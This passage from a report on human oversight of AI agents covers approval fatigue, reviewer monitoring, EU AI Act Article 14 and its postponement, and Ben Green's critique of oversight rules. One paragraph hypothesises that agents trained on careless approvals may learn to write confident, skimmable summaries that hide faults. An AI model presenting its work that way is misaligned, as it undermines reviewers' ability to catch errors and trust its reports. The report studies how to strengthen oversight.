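| Displays direct attention to what matters | Trapsilawati's air traffic experiments | Better awareness and a smaller loss when the aid failed |
| Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | The Navy's engine-monitoring experiments | Better detection for a while; lasting skill not tested |
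| Companies plant errors | Anthropic's dangerous commands | Showed how many people caught, not whether planting helps |
| Reviewers learn which errors to expect | Volvo's test-track training | 16 of 60 trained drivers still hit the object |

None of these tests followed people supervising agents in their own jobs over months. The Volvo result gives particular reason to doubt training, since the session was not clearly more effective than a manual.

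Several proposals aim to reduce *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because there is so much of it. Companies could limit what an agent may do without permission, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgement. The agent could finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, and software could check anything that doesn't require judgement. Companies could also enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, and stop people from approving work they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues cite related research for these ideas but no trial showing that they help people catch more of an agent's faults. Claude Code users do reject far more plans than single commands, which gives some reason to expect that fewer, larger decisions would get more attention.

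The paper also suggests monitoring the reviewers. If they approve just as much in less time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, they may no longer be checking. The second measure is new and untested. The paper acknowledges that both would amount to workplace surveillance. Reviewers who knew about them could also leave a page open for longer to appear to spend more time reviewing.

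Careless approval could also affect the agents if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. Agents may then learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make faults harder to spot and lead reviewers to approve still more. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to check approvals independently before training on them.

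### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category.

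The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

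Article 14 therefore covers both understanding and influence, and a placebo stop button would not satisfy it. The provision on awareness of automation bias is weaker because people can know about a bias and still have it. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompting doctors to think at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about common errors.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, so there is no experience yet of how well Article 14 works.

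### Green's criticism and the case for oversight rules

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that, according to the evidence, people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because an official appears to be in charge. This gives governments a false sense of security and lets them and their suppliers blame the official when something goes wrong.

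In this report's terms, Green fears that oversight rules give institutions an illusion of control and put their staff in a moral crumple zone. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan.

The best defence of Article 14 is that it places the first duty on the provider. If people cannot correct a system in practice, the provider has not designed it for effective oversight and has broken the rule. People also need the legal power to override a system in order to influence it, though that power is not enough. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County could act on their doubts about faulty scores only because they were allowed to override the scores.

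Oversight can also make it clearer who is responsible. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that nobody can be held properly accountable if people give up control entirely. They would let AI handle routine, low-risk work alone, require supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people when the risks are high. They add that the person's decision must actually change the outcome. Without that condition, a person could be held responsible for an outcome they had no influence over.

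Much of the disagreement depends on what an agency would do without an oversight rule. If it would use the algorithm anyway, the rule at least gives someone the power to object. If the promise of human oversight persuades the agency or the public to accept a bad algorithm, Green is right that the rule does harm. His demand for evidence is compatible with Article 14, which requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Regulators could ask providers to test, before a system goes into use, what share of planted faults overseers catch.
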